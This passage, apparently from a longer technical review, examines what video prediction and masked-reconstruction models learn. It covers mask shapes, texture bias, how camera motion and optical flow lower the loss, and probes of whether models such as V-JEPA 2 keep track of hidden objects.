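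They also compared mask shapes, as did Tong and colleagues, who developed VideoMAE at about the same time. The table gives the percentage of actions that each model recognised after fine-tuning on labelled videos. Kinetics-400 is a large collection of human action clips.

| Mask | Share hidden | Tong and colleagues, Something-Something V2 | Tong and colleagues, Kinetics-400 | Feichtenhofer and colleagues, Kinetics-400 |
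|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 90% | 69.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Tube | 75% | 68.0 | 79.8 | – |
| Random | 90% | 68.3 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Whole frames | 87.5% | 61.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Whole frames | 75% | – | – | 79.1 |
| Blocks | 75% | – | – | 83.2 |

On Kinetics-400, tube masks beat random masks by half a point in one study and lost by nearly a point in the other, which used a larger model. Tong and colleagues say that Kinetics videos are mostly stationary and tied to their scenes, so the handling of time matters less there. Leakage does happen, but blocking it with tube masks changed recognition accuracy by only about a point in either direction.

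Both groups found that masking whole frames works poorly. Tong and colleagues think the task is too easy because the model can find a matching patch in a visible frame, while Feichtenhofer and colleagues think it is too hard because the model has to predict the past and future from one or two frames. Feichtenhofer and colleagues' accuracy fell further when they hid more frames, which better fits their explanation. The two groups could both be right if the background is too easy to predict and the moving parts are too hard.

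Accuracy after fine-tuning is also an indirect measure of what the model learned from reconstruction, because the model learns from the labels too. When Tong and colleagues froze VideoMAE and trained only a linear classifier on its features, accuracy on Something-Something V2 was 38.9%, compared with 69.6% after fine-tuning.

In *AdaMAE*, Bandara, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to choose which patches stay visible, and rewarded it for picking patches that raised the expected reconstruction error. The network picked more patches from regions rich in detail or change, which let them hide 95% of each video. The quieter regions could evidently be reconstructed from few visible patches.

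Covering a ball with any of these masks differs from hiding it behind a sofa, because the model must still predict the ball's pixels. It may be able to infer them from a visible edge or another frame. When a sofa hides the ball, forgetting it adds no error until it reappears. Heavier masking makes inpainting harder but doesn't add hidden objects to remember, which may be one reason VideoMAE showed only brief signs of hidden balls.

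### Which parts of an image help recognition

Even if a model reconstructs an image well, the features that reduce the error most may not identify what the image shows. Balestriero and LeCun tested this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) using principal component analysis, which ranks pixel patterns by how much of a dataset's variance they carry. In natural photographs, the highest-ranked patterns are broad and smooth, and the lowest-ranked contain fine detail.

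Balestriero and LeCun filtered the small photographs of the TinyImageNet dataset and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the leading principal components, which held 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the trailing components, which held 20% (the two sets overlap slightly). The best linear autoencoder keeps exactly the leading components. When Balestriero and LeCun trained deep autoencoders, these also learned to reconstruct the leading components first, and they learned the detail that helped recognition most last and slowly. This could explain why the recognition accuracy of masked autoencoders keeps rising long after their reconstructions look good.

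In another experiment, they trained two autoencoders on photographs from ten classes and added a classification loss to one of them. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but classifiers trained on their features had an accuracy of about 50% for one and almost 90% for the other.

The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so 45% accuracy is about 90 times better than guessing, and the leading components are far from uninformative. On images without backgrounds, reconstruction and recognition used much the same components. Predicting a class label is also different from having a concept of an object, since a classifier can use fine details such as fur and feathers as well as outlines.

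The choice of corruption also matters. Balestriero and LeCun found that masking made the features learned by reconstruction more useful for recognition on photographs, although the best patch size varied between datasets. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where reconstruction already produced useful features, masking anything larger than single pixels made them less useful. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise makes no difference to a linear autoencoder's usefulness for recognition. Diffusion models train on Gaussian noise, but they are deep networks that learn from many noise levels, so the proof doesn't establish what they learn. *From Pixels to Components* (2025) masks principal components instead of patches, because hidden and visible patches often share redundant information such as the background.

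### Still photographs in place of video

Photographs are quite a good substitute for video clips in pre-training, which suggests that video models do not learn mainly from movement. On Something-Something V2, Tong and colleagues' network scored 32.6% with no pre-training, 64.8% after masked reconstruction of photographs, and 69.6% after the same task on video. Pre-training on photographs gave 87% of the improvement that video gave. Feichtenhofer and colleagues found a larger advantage for video on the same test, 72.1% against 65.6% for photographs. However, all of these networks were then fine-tuned on labelled videos, which could have taught them about motion, and the photograph collection had over a million images against a few hundred thousand clips at most.

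*Efficient Image Pre-Training with Siamese Cropped Masked Autoencoders* (Eymaël, Vandeghen et al., 2024) removes motion from a method that seemed to depend on it. That method, SiamMAE, shows a network one full video frame and 5% of a later one, and the network fills in the rest. Its developers argued that it learns object boundaries from motion. CropMAE instead uses two crops of a single photograph, one inside the other. The network sees the whole larger crop but only 2 of the 196 patches in the smaller one. The network can solve the task by finding where the small crop belongs and redrawing that part at the right scale.

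Eymaël and colleagues tested the features on DAVIS, a benchmark that gives a method the outlines of objects in the first frame of a video and scores how well it tracks them through the rest. After 400 passes through the training data, CropMAE scored 60.4 and their own version of SiamMAE scored 57.9. Part of this gap may come from CropMAE's training photographs, which were chosen to show objects clearly. When CropMAE was trained on frames from the same Kinetics videos as SiamMAE, it scored 58.6. The published SiamMAE scored 62.0 after five times as much training.

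The two crops had to differ. With identical crops, a network can copy every patch from the same position, and the DAVIS score dropped to 36.6. A high masking ratio also helped, and hiding only 75% of the small crop lowered the score to 45.3. Matching patches across a shift and a change of scale is evidently enough to score well on DAVIS, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has learned how objects move.

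Eymaël and colleagues go further and conclude that current methods do not learn object boundaries from explicit motion. Their experiment shows that a network *can* learn boundaries without it, but SiamMAE may still have used the motion in its training data. Cropping can imitate a camera's pan or zoom but not the bending of a joint. On a test that follows the joints of moving people, SiamMAE placed 46.1% of joints within the stricter tolerance, compared with 43.6% for CropMAE.

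More recent work finds a similar bias toward appearance in features from video models. In *SemanticMoments*, Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on consistent appearance is often the simplest way to reach a low loss in masked and predictive training. They built 250 sets of three generated videos: a reference, one with the same motion but a changed subject, style, setting or viewpoint, and one with the same appearance but a different motion. Existing methods often matched the reference to the video with the same appearance rather than the one with the same motion.

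But their remedy required no new training. Besides averaging a pretrained network's features over time, they recorded how much the features varied and whether the variation was lopsided. This matched motions better than the existing methods did, so the features already contained some information about movement that averaging had discarded. The bias they measured therefore comes partly from how people summarise video features, not only from the training loss.

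### Texture bias and its revisions

Researchers suspect that vision networks depend on texture largely because of results from image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a standard network classified the image as an Indian elephant. People mostly classified such images by shape. The same kind of network learned to use shape when it was trained on images with altered textures, so the bias came from the training data and not from the architecture alone.

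Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original test because the "texture" in its images also included colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes, it kept 28%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%.

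They conclude that the older networks relied on local shape. The 80% result is weaker evidence against texture than it appears, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture in place. A video predictor can continue small contours and parts into a gap much as it continues a pattern, because they are also local information. The experiments therefore weaken the case that networks rely only on surface texture, but they don't show that networks represent whole objects.

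### Outlines without permanence

Texture statistics are related to objects, because a texture usually stops where an object stops. A model that continues a cat's fur past the edge of the cat will predict fur on the sofa, so it can lower its loss by learning where the cat ends. The power spectrum may also reflect objects. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) cites an explanation that the inverse-square pattern arises because natural images are collages of independent objects of many sizes.

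CropMAE supports this reply. Eymaël and colleagues show attention maps that follow object boundaries, although the maps come from one selected part of one layer. They trained the network on single photographs, and everything in the small crop was also visible in the large one. This training could teach the network outlines, but it did not encourage learning object permanence, because the network never had to remember something that had gone out of view.

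The loss also gives much more weight to outlines than to the return of a hidden object. The ball in the earlier example has a radius of 16 pixels, so drawing the radius one pixel too large adds a ring of about 100 wrong pixels. Over 60 visible frames, that makes about 6,000 wrong pixels, compared with about 1,600 for leaving the whole ball out of the two frames after it reappears. If every clip shows such a ball but only one in 20 hides it, the edge error adds about 75 times as much to the average loss. But a model can avoid most of the edge error by shifting the ball's pixels by the right amount from the previous frame, so a sharp, accurate edge doesn't prove that the model has separated the ball from the floor.

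## How camera motion and smooth image flow lower the loss

When a camera moves, nearly every pixel changes, but a model can predict the next frame well by shifting each part of the last frame by the right amount, whatever that part shows. Image flow, also called optical flow, is the displacement of each image point from one frame to the next. If only the camera moves, its movement and the distance to each surface determine the whole flow.

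### Six numbers and a depth map

A camera can move along three axes and turn about the same three. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be its sideways, vertical and forward movement, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be its tilt, pan and roll. An image point lies at $(x,y)$, measured from the centre of the picture, and shows a surface at depth $Z$. With $f$ as the focal length, *The Right Spin* (2022) gives the flow $(u,v)$ at that point as

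$$u=\frac{-fU+xW}{Z}+\frac{A}{f}xy-Bf-\frac{B}{f}x^2+Cy$$

$$v=\frac{-fV+yW}{Z}+Af+\frac{A}{f}y^2-\frac{B}{f}xy-Cx$$

The depth $Z$ appears only in the fractions that contain $U$, $V$ and $W$, so it doesn't affect how the image moves when the camera only turns. When the camera changes position, near things shift more than far things, an effect called parallax.

The table applies the formulas to a point 100 pixels right of the centre, for an example camera with a focal length of 256 pixels.

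| Camera movement per frame | Shift if the surface is 1 m away | Shift if it is 4 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Pan of 0.9 degrees | 4.6 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| 2 cm sideways | 5.1 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 2 cm forward | 2.0 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

For a given depth map, the flow is a weighted sum of six fixed patterns, one for each way the camera can move. In *Dimensions of Motion*, Bowen, Tucker and colleagues (2021) add two more patterns for cases where the focal length is unknown. They note that the formulas are good approximations only when the camera turns and advances a little between frames. For such small motions, the six weights and the depth map determine all 131,072 displacement values of a 256 by 256 image. The depth map is large, but it changes little from one frame to the next.

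Bowen and colleagues describe a moving object's flow with the same six patterns, multiplied by a mask that is 1 inside the object and 0 elsewhere. Each rigid object therefore needs its own mask and up to six numbers, or three if it moves without turning. The ball from the earlier example would need its own mask and numbers to correct the flow in 1.2% of the image, while the camera's six numbers affect every pixel.

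### Continuing the last flow

A model doesn't have to work out the six numbers to benefit from them. Let $F_t$ be the flow that led to the current frame $I_t$. If the motion is steady, the same displacements will apply again, so the model can predict

$$\hat{I}_{t+1}(p)=I_t\big(p-F_t(p)\big)$$

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 2, 7, 4, 9, 1, 5 in one frame and 7, 4, 9, 1, 5, 3 in the next, so everything has moved one place to the left. Repeating that shift gives 4, 9, 1, 5, 3 and an empty place at the right, where new scenery enters. If the camera keeps panning at the same speed, these five values are correct, whereas copying the last frame would get all five wrong. The same rule works whether the pixels show a face, a wall or random dots.

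Copying misplaces the picture in proportion to its speed, while extrapolation misplaces it only in proportion to the change in its speed. If a pan slows from 1 pixel per frame to 0.9, copying is off by 0.9 pixels and extrapolation by 0.1, so extrapolation has about 1/81 of the squared error. Even this 0.1-pixel error adds over 20 times as much to the loss as forgetting the hidden ball did in the earlier example.

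The rule has three weak points, all in places where objects matter. The first is background that comes into view. If the camera moves sideways past a sofa 1 m away with a wall 4 m away, the sofa shifts by 5.1 pixels and the wall by 1.3. Along a vertical edge of the sofa 100 pixels high, this uncovers a strip of about 380 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. The last frame doesn't show what is in that strip. Continuing the wall's texture usually predicts it well, but not if a ball is lying behind the sofa.

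Extrapolating flow can also go wrong when one object covers another. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, the flow sends the ball's pixels and the sofa's pixels to the same place, and the model can draw only one of them. If it draws the sofa, the predicted frame no longer contains the ball, so the next extrapolation has no ball to move. Collisions cause errors as well, because a ball that hits a brick changes direction, while its last flow predicts that it continues straight on. Under teacher forcing, each of these errors lasts only a frame or two.

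### Models that move pixels instead of representing things

Some video predictors have this rule built into their design. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, trained models on recordings of ten robot arms pushing objects around in bins. Their simplest version, dynamic neural advection (DNA), does not paint the next frame from scratch. For each pixel, it predicts where in the previous frame that pixel came from:

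$$\hat{I}_t(x,y)=\sum_{k,l}\hat{m}_{xy}(k,l)\,\hat{I}_{t-1}(x-k,\,y-l)$$

Here $\hat{m}_{xy}(k,l)$ is the probability that the pixel at $(x,y)$ moved there from $k$ columns and $l$ rows away. The sum covers a 5 by 5 window, so the model can't represent motion of more than two pixels per step in any direction. When the probability is spread over several source pixels, the model averages them and the picture blurs.

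A second version shares motions between pixels. It predicts ten shifts for the whole image, applies each one to the previous frame, and uses masks to blend the results. An eleventh mask copies the static background unchanged. Finn and colleagues found that the masks came to pick out things that moved in a consistent direction. On videos of people, the background mask separated the person from the room without labels for either.

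These models predicted the robot videos better than networks of the same design that output pixel values or the change since the last frame. The advantage was larger for objects that were absent from training. This makes sense, because a model can shift a new toy across the picture without having learned what it looks like. Finn and colleagues consider it a strength that their models don't need to store the appearance of anything, since the previous frame already shows it. They also say that the models group pixels that move together but do not explicitly extract an internal representation of objects.

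The previous frame doesn't show objects that something else is covering, so a model can't recover them by copying pixels from it. Finn and colleagues knew that regions coming back into view might have no good source nearby, so they let the network generate some new pixels. In principle, the network could have used its recurrent memory to redraw a hidden object. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017) found in *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* that this did not happen reliably. They marked a pixel on a stationary object and followed the model's estimate of its position while the robot's arm passed in front. As the arm covered the object, the estimated probability that the pixel was still in its old place fell, and it stayed low after the arm had moved on. The model had overwritten the object and now predicted that the marked pixel was moving with the arm.

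Their remedy was to keep the first frame available throughout the prediction. At every step the new model blends the moved pixels with an unmoved copy of that frame:

$$\hat{I}_{t+1}=I_0M_{N+1}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{I}_t^{(i)}M_i$$

$I_0$ is the first frame, the $\tilde{I}_t^{(i)}$ are $N$ shifted copies of the latest frame, and the masks $M$ set how much each of these images contributes at every pixel. Once the arm has passed, the model can restore the object by copying it from $I_0$.

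Ebert and colleagues tested both models on a real robot, which had to push one object to a goal without disturbing another that its gripper might hide. With the new model, the robot brought familiar objects an average of 8.2 pixels closer to the goal and unfamiliar ones 10.6 pixels closer, in images 64 pixels wide. With the old model, the averages were 3.5 and 0.8 pixels. The object that should have stayed still moved by about a pixel with either model. In a pushing task where nothing was hidden, the old model did about as well as the new one, which suggests that better handling of hidden objects produced the gain. But the test covered only eight arrangements.

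This success required much less than object permanence. The shortened formula assumes that hidden objects keep still. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, the first frame shows it only at its starting point. Ebert and colleagues also describe a fuller version that shifts pixels from every earlier frame, but they found that it worked no better for their robot. The model still lost track of objects that were covered repeatedly. It kept an old picture to copy from, and all the masks had to learn was when copying would lower the loss.

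### How a large generator handles the camera

Current video generators can do more than move pixels, so their treatment of the camera has to be measured. In *AC3D* (2024), Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues examined a diffusion model with 11.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 million captioned videos. They generated 200 videos, estimated the flow at each stage of noise removal, and separated slow, smooth movement from quick movement. Videos with camera motion had more slow movement than videos in which only the scene moved, but about as much quick movement.

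About 84% of the slow movement was in place after the first tenth of the noise removal. Quick movement did not take shape until about 40% of the way through. In one example, the camera's path was complete after the first tenth, while a person's hands were still changing at the halfway point.

The experiment followed a fully trained model as it generated individual videos, so it doesn't show whether the model also learned camera motion first during training. Because heavy noise hides fine movement, a diffusion model would settle the broad motion first even if it had learned fine movement earlier. To find the order of learning, researchers would have to compare saved copies of a model from successive stages of training.

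Ebert and colleagues trained a much smaller model on recordings from a stationary camera. With 5% of their 44,000 recordings, the predicted arm moved but passed straight through the objects, which stayed where they were. With 30%, the predicted objects moved but were badly smeared, and with all the recordings they were sharper. The model evidently needed less data to predict the arm's motion than to predict its effect on other things. But the comparison varies the amount of data, not the length of training, so it is only indirect evidence about the order in which a model learns the two during training.

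Bahmani and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict the camera's position and orientation, using 900 videos for fitting and 100 for testing. Accuracy began to improve at about the ninth of the model's 32 blocks and was highest in blocks 13 to 21. The model had received no camera positions in training, so it had apparently learned to estimate them because they helped it remove noise. Estimating them takes more than recording which way the pixels last moved. However, the test videos were mostly walks through motionless rooms, so the probes did not show whether the model could separate the camera's movement from an object's.

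That separation failed when the developers added camera controls. Programs that estimate camera positions often fail on videos with moving objects, so collections with camera labels contain mostly static scenes. Models fine-tuned on such a collection produced scenes with less movement. Bahmani and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate camera instructions with static scenes. They added 20,000 videos of moving scenes filmed by fixed cameras, whose positions don't need to be estimated. They report that this restored much of the lost movement, which they judged by watching the results. Without the extra videos, two standard scores for realism were about 17% and 4% worse on varied footage, but neither score measures object motion.

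More recent generators still mix camera motion and object motion. *SIFT* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) calls this "motion entanglement" and gives examples from Veo 3, Kling and Wan. When the prompt describes a camera circling a still object, the object often drifts too. When it describes a moving object and a fixed camera, the camera often follows the object. *SIFT* attributes this to the training videos, in which cameras and objects usually move together, and to the loss, which rewards the right colour at each pixel regardless of whether camera motion or object motion produced it.

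Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation with an experiment modelled on the frame shuffling of Chefer and colleagues. They added noise to 1,000 videos and measured the loss of a Wan model with 1.3 billion parameters. The loss stayed almost the same when they replaced the caption with an unrelated one or shuffled the frames. It was much higher when the model received shuffled frames but had to match the original order, which is unsurprising because the input then contradicts the target. The other two results suggest that the model mostly cleans up the motion that remains visible through the noise, which they call a reconstruction shortcut.

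The shuffling result also limits how much of the low loss flow extrapolation can explain. Shuffling destroys smooth flow, so a model that depended on it should have done worse. In this kind of training, the noisy clip already shows roughly where things are in every frame, so extrapolating motion helps little. Extrapolation should matter more for next-frame predictors and diffusion models that continue a clip from a few clean frames.

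Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model generate video from pure noise and a caption, with no real video as input. Two classifiers then check whether the result shows camera motion, object motion, both or neither. A small reconstruction loss on real videos preserves picture quality. In their comparison, both human raters and an automatic judge scored the tuned model highest. However, the classifiers were right only 78% and 83% of the time on held-out videos, and the four categories don't measure whether an object that moves does so correctly.

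Other recent systems separate camera motion from object motion by design. *MoRight* (2026) generates the scene as a fixed camera would see it, and a second stream adds the camera's movement. *MotionInsight* (2026) diagnoses faulty object motion in generated videos by tracking points on the object and getting the camera's position from a separate program. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) steers the camera of a trained generator, without further training, by applying displacement fields during denoising. So developers can treat camera motion largely as an image warp, but they still find it useful to supply the distinction between camera and object motion from outside the model.

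### Camera habits and the direction of time

People also move cameras in habitual ways, which networks can exploit. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell from optical flow alone, without colour or texture, whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The task seems to require knowledge of events, for example that water falls and that people dive into pools but not out of them.

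On UCF101, a collection of human action videos, the network was right 98% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from black borders, which 46% of the videos had. Video compression leaves faint traces in the borders that differ between forward and backward play. After Wei and colleagues blanked the borders completely, accuracy fell to 90%. They then grouped the videos on which the network was most confident, and found groups in which the camera tilted down or zoomed in. On videos that they could stabilise, removing the camera's movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

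A score of 75% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. On a larger set of videos without borders or camera motion, a retrained network reached 81%, the same as people who saw equally short clips. Another version, trained only on simulated billiards, was right on 85% of real billiard shots. The simulations had no film-maker's habits to learn from, so it must have used the way the balls moved. The network used both camera conventions and real physical regularities because both predicted the answer.

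Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) had a similar problem in *SpeedNet*, where they trained a network to detect videos played at double speed. Without precautions, it scored 96.9% on new videos from the Kinetics collection but only 57.4% on a second collection. They attribute the difference to artificial cues such as traces of compression. When they varied the size and frame rate of the clips and put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch, the network scored 75.6% on Kinetics and 73.6% on the second collection. The batching mattered most. Without it, the network scored 88.2% on Kinetics and 59.3% on the second collection.

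A simple network that received only the average amount of flow in each frame scored about 55% on both collections, so camera motion was not the main cause in this case. Extreme camera motion still caused errors, because SpeedNet tended to classify videos with large shifts between frames as double speed.

Both networks were classifiers, but a video predictor can use the same regularities. If camera operators usually zoom in slowly and hold the shot, a predictor can lower its loss on both training and held-out clips by learning this habit.

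### What parallax teaches

The flow equations also provide an argument for video prediction. A sideways camera movement shifts each surface in inverse proportion to its depth, so a model that predicts the shifts correctly has information about the shape of the scene. Bowen and colleagues used this relationship to train a network that estimates a depth map from one photograph. The equations then convert this map into the set of flows that a moving camera could produce. The loss is the distance between the flow measured in the video and the nearest flow in this set. On videos of house interiors, the network estimated depth about as well as earlier methods that also needed camera positions or some depth measurements.

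Image flow depends on depth only when the camera changes position. A pan from a tripod produces the same flow at every depth, so a model can predict it perfectly without learning anything about distance. Steady movement also gives a next-frame predictor little reason to learn depth, because the last flow already includes depth's effect. In the table's example, a camera that switches from moving sideways to moving forward changes the near point's flow from 5.1 pixels leftward to 2.0 pixels rightward. A model that knew the depth and the new movement could predict this change, while extrapolating from the last flow would miss by 7.1 pixels. In ordinary footage, though, no model can foresee the switch, and one frame later extrapolation works again. Learning depth lowers the loss more when a robot or game model receives the movement as a command.

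Masked training also rewards learning depth more, because the visible patches can reveal how the camera moved between two frames, and a depth map then gives the displacement of everything under the mask. Models can therefore learn from camera motion about surfaces, distances and which surface will cover another. Probes by Bahmani and colleagues suggest that a large generator does learn something like this.

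Depth alone does not identify objects, and a moving object can make the depth estimate wrong. If a car drives alongside the camera at the same speed, it stays in the same place in the picture. Its flow is therefore zero, and the equations for a static scene put it infinitely far away. To avoid such errors, a model must allow for things that move by themselves.

Bowen and colleagues took this further step by adding a second output, which gives each pixel a short code. Training encourages pixels on the same object to share a code, because the method lets each code have its own motion. They trained this version on videos of people walking around cities, with no labels for people or cars. A network can therefore learn to group pixels this way from flow, but theirs had help that an ordinary video predictor lacks, since the equations were built into it and a pretrained program measured the flow.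 The codes also describe only a single image, so once a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, no code represents her.

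## What a model keeps of an object it can no longer see

Extrapolating image flow does not keep track of a pedestrian after a van drives in front of her. A model can estimate her position by assuming she keeps walking, but if she gets into the van, the model has to follow the van instead.

### Earlier tests with containers and screens

*Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues, 2020) introduces LA-CATER, a dataset built around this difference. It contains 14,000 rendered ten-second videos of simple solids that move and cover one another. The task is to draw a box around a small golden ball in every frame, including frames that don't show it. The labels record whether the ball is visible, behind another object (occluded), covered by a container (contained), or inside a container that is sliding away (carried).

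OPNet starts from the boxes that a detector draws around visible objects. One recurrent module picks which object to follow, and a second turns that object's path into a position for the ball. During training, OPNet received the ball's true position in every frame, hidden or not. Its boxes overlapped the true ones by 78.8% when the ball was occluded, 76.8% when it was contained and 56.0% when it was carried. A transformer did about as well on occluded balls (80.4%) but reached only 28.3% on carried ones. Over all frames, OPNet scored 81.9% and the transformer 80.3%. A container carries the ball in only 4.2% of test frames, so the average score hides the transformer's failure on them, as an average loss also can.

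A hand-written rule that follows whatever object is nearest to the ball's last known position scored 55.9% on carried balls, which makes OPNet's result less impressive. With perfect boxes in place of the detector's, OPNet beat the rule, 76.4% to 59.3%. When Shamsian and colleagues withheld the ball's position in frames where it was hidden, OPNet's score on carried balls fell to 27.5%. But they had also added a penalty for moving the predicted box between frames, which favours predicting that the ball stays where it disappeared.

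*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced TCOW, a benchmark that uses outlines instead of boxes. It marks a target in the first frame, and in every later frame the model must outline the target, the object in front of it and the container around it. On new simulated scenes, the model's outlines overlapped the true ones by 70.5% for the object in front and 71.6% for the container, but only 16.6% for a fully hidden target. A rule that continued the target's last velocity scored 15.6%, though it had the advantage of being given the target's true outline and the exact moment it disappeared. On real videos of cup games, the model's overlap for containers was 7.6%. The model did very poorly when someone shuffled identical cups, and it failed on every video of one container inside another.

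The newest results on LA-CATER come from a model trained without labels, *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026). It reserves a slot for each object and monitors how strongly the slot matches the current frame. When the match drops, the model freezes the slot's record of the object's appearance, and a separate module keeps updating the object's position. That module learns only from where objects reappear. On carried balls, iSEE scored 78.7, close to the 81.0 of a tracker trained with labels. The score is the percentage of hidden frames with sufficient overlap, so it isn't comparable with OPNet's. Slots alone aren't enough to track hidden objects. SlotContrast, the slot model that iSEE extends, scored 3.5 because it keeps updating a hidden object's slot with whatever is visible. With a moving camera, iSEE's score fell to 46.3, while the tracker trained with labels scored 81.1.

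### A probe for hidden objects

All the successful systems had either labels for objects or a mechanism for retaining them. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar (2026) examine what general video predictors retain without either. They began with films of magic tricks, such as a coin leaving a closed hand. The prediction error of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, followed the amount of motion rather than the moments viewers had rated as surprising. Either the model made no prediction about the coin, or its average error was too coarse a measure to reveal one.

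To tell these apart, Xie and Alanwar directly examine the prediction for the hidden region, using what they call a belief probe. They render a ball moving along a straight row, sometimes with other shapes moving above it. From a chosen frame, they continue the video in two versions, one in which the ball keeps moving and one in which it vanishes. The two versions are identical outside the ball's path.

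V-JEPA 2's encoder receives the half second before the split and everything after it except the strip where the ball would travel. No screen appears in the picture, and the strip is simply missing from the input. The predictor then estimates the strip's features, $\hat z$. The same encoder also processes each complete world, which gives the true features $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$. The relative distance is

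$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1-\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

If $e$ is above zero, the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. The main result, P(present), is the share of 60 scenes in which this happens. Xie and Alanwar compute it for each two-frame step (0.27 seconds).

Random guessing would score 0.5, but a model with no memory would fill the strip with background and score near zero, so one control repeats the test without ever drawing a ball. For the opposite comparison, a simple baseline copies the encoder's features from the last visible frame. In the container version, a visible box closes over the ball, stays put or moves away with it, and later opens. The table gives P(present) for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes. The times listed for the container version are how long the box was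 closed.

| Test | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, copied features | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Control for moving ball | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary ball, copied features | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Control for stationary ball | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
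| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ball in a stationary box | – | – | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The moving ball is gone from the prediction after one step. The fall from 0.92 to 0.00 is much larger than the uncertainty from using 60 scenes, which is about 0.13 either way for a proportion near 0.5. Model size made little difference. ViT-L fell from 0.58 to 0.00, and the larger ViT-g fell from 0.98 to 0.17. V-JEPA 2 keeps a stationary ball in some scenes, but less reliably than the baseline that copies old features.

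The size of the ball made little difference either. From half a second on, ViT-H kept a moving ball in 3% of scenes when its radius was 4 pixels and in 2% when it was 32 pixels. Under the loss-share account, large balls should last longer because forgetting them adds more to the loss, so something else must also limit V-JEPA 2. Xie and Alanwar used one renderer, one straight path and one speed, and they have not run this two-world test on real footage of objects going out of sight.

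### Filling in from the neighbours

That something else may be the way the predictor fills gaps. In another version of the test, Xie and Alanwar left the strip visible in the last four frames, so the ball was visible before and after the gap. A model that tracked the ball could have connected the two. But the later view of the ball changed only the hidden step right next to it, and only from 0.00 to 0.15. The predictor seems to use only what comes immediately before and after the gap.

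The model's training may encourage this. V-JEPA 2 trains on tube masks, which can leave a hidden region's surroundings visible at the same instant. The probe leaves most of the picture visible, while pretraining hides about 90% of it. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a fixed block in every frame and let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds. They also hid a random 90% of the rest of the picture, except for the ball's approach. ViT-H then kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, with P(present) between 0.87 and 1.00. Without the extra masking, P(present) had dropped to 0.52 after one step.

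Removing information improved the memory, presumably because the predictor had too few neighbours to fill from and had to use the past. ViT-L and ViT-g did not improve and still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The local-filling explanation is only a hypothesis, and the mask's shape alone can't be the cause, because later training with the same kind of mask lengthened the memory.

### A trace below the threshold

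P(present) records which world is nearer, not how near it is. For ViT-H, $e$ moved only from +0.014 to −0.030 in the step where P(present) collapsed from 0.92 to 0.00. The control without a ball stood at −0.094, so the prediction still differed from one with no ball at all. To measure what remained, Xie and Alanwar projected the prediction onto the line between the two worlds:

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\hat z-z_{\text{absent}},\;z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert^2}$$

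An $\alpha$ of 1 corresponds to the world with the ball, and 0 to the world without it. For the moving ball, $\alpha$ was 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, while the control stayed near 0.13. Copied features scored 0.87 and 0.53 at the same times. A trace of the ball therefore lasts for the whole test, but $\alpha$ is below the midpoint of 0.5, so the prediction counts as "absent". The trace is specific to the ball's expected position, because a ball that had left the frame produced almost the same value as no ball.

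The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model forgets the ball. V-JEPA 2 trains on absolute error, which favours the median, so a model that gave the ball a 40% chance of still being there would do best to predict plain background. The probe can't distinguish that kind of uncertainty from a faint memory, and Xie and Alanwar have not calibrated it on a predictor whose true probabilities they know.

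The encoder's features, by contrast, do contain information about the ball. A linear probe on them detected a visible ball perfectly, even one with a radius of 4 pixels. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, the box's features still revealed with 91 to 100% accuracy whether the ball was inside. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this isn't memory from one clip to the next. The predictor receives the same features, but when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for the opened box, the probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

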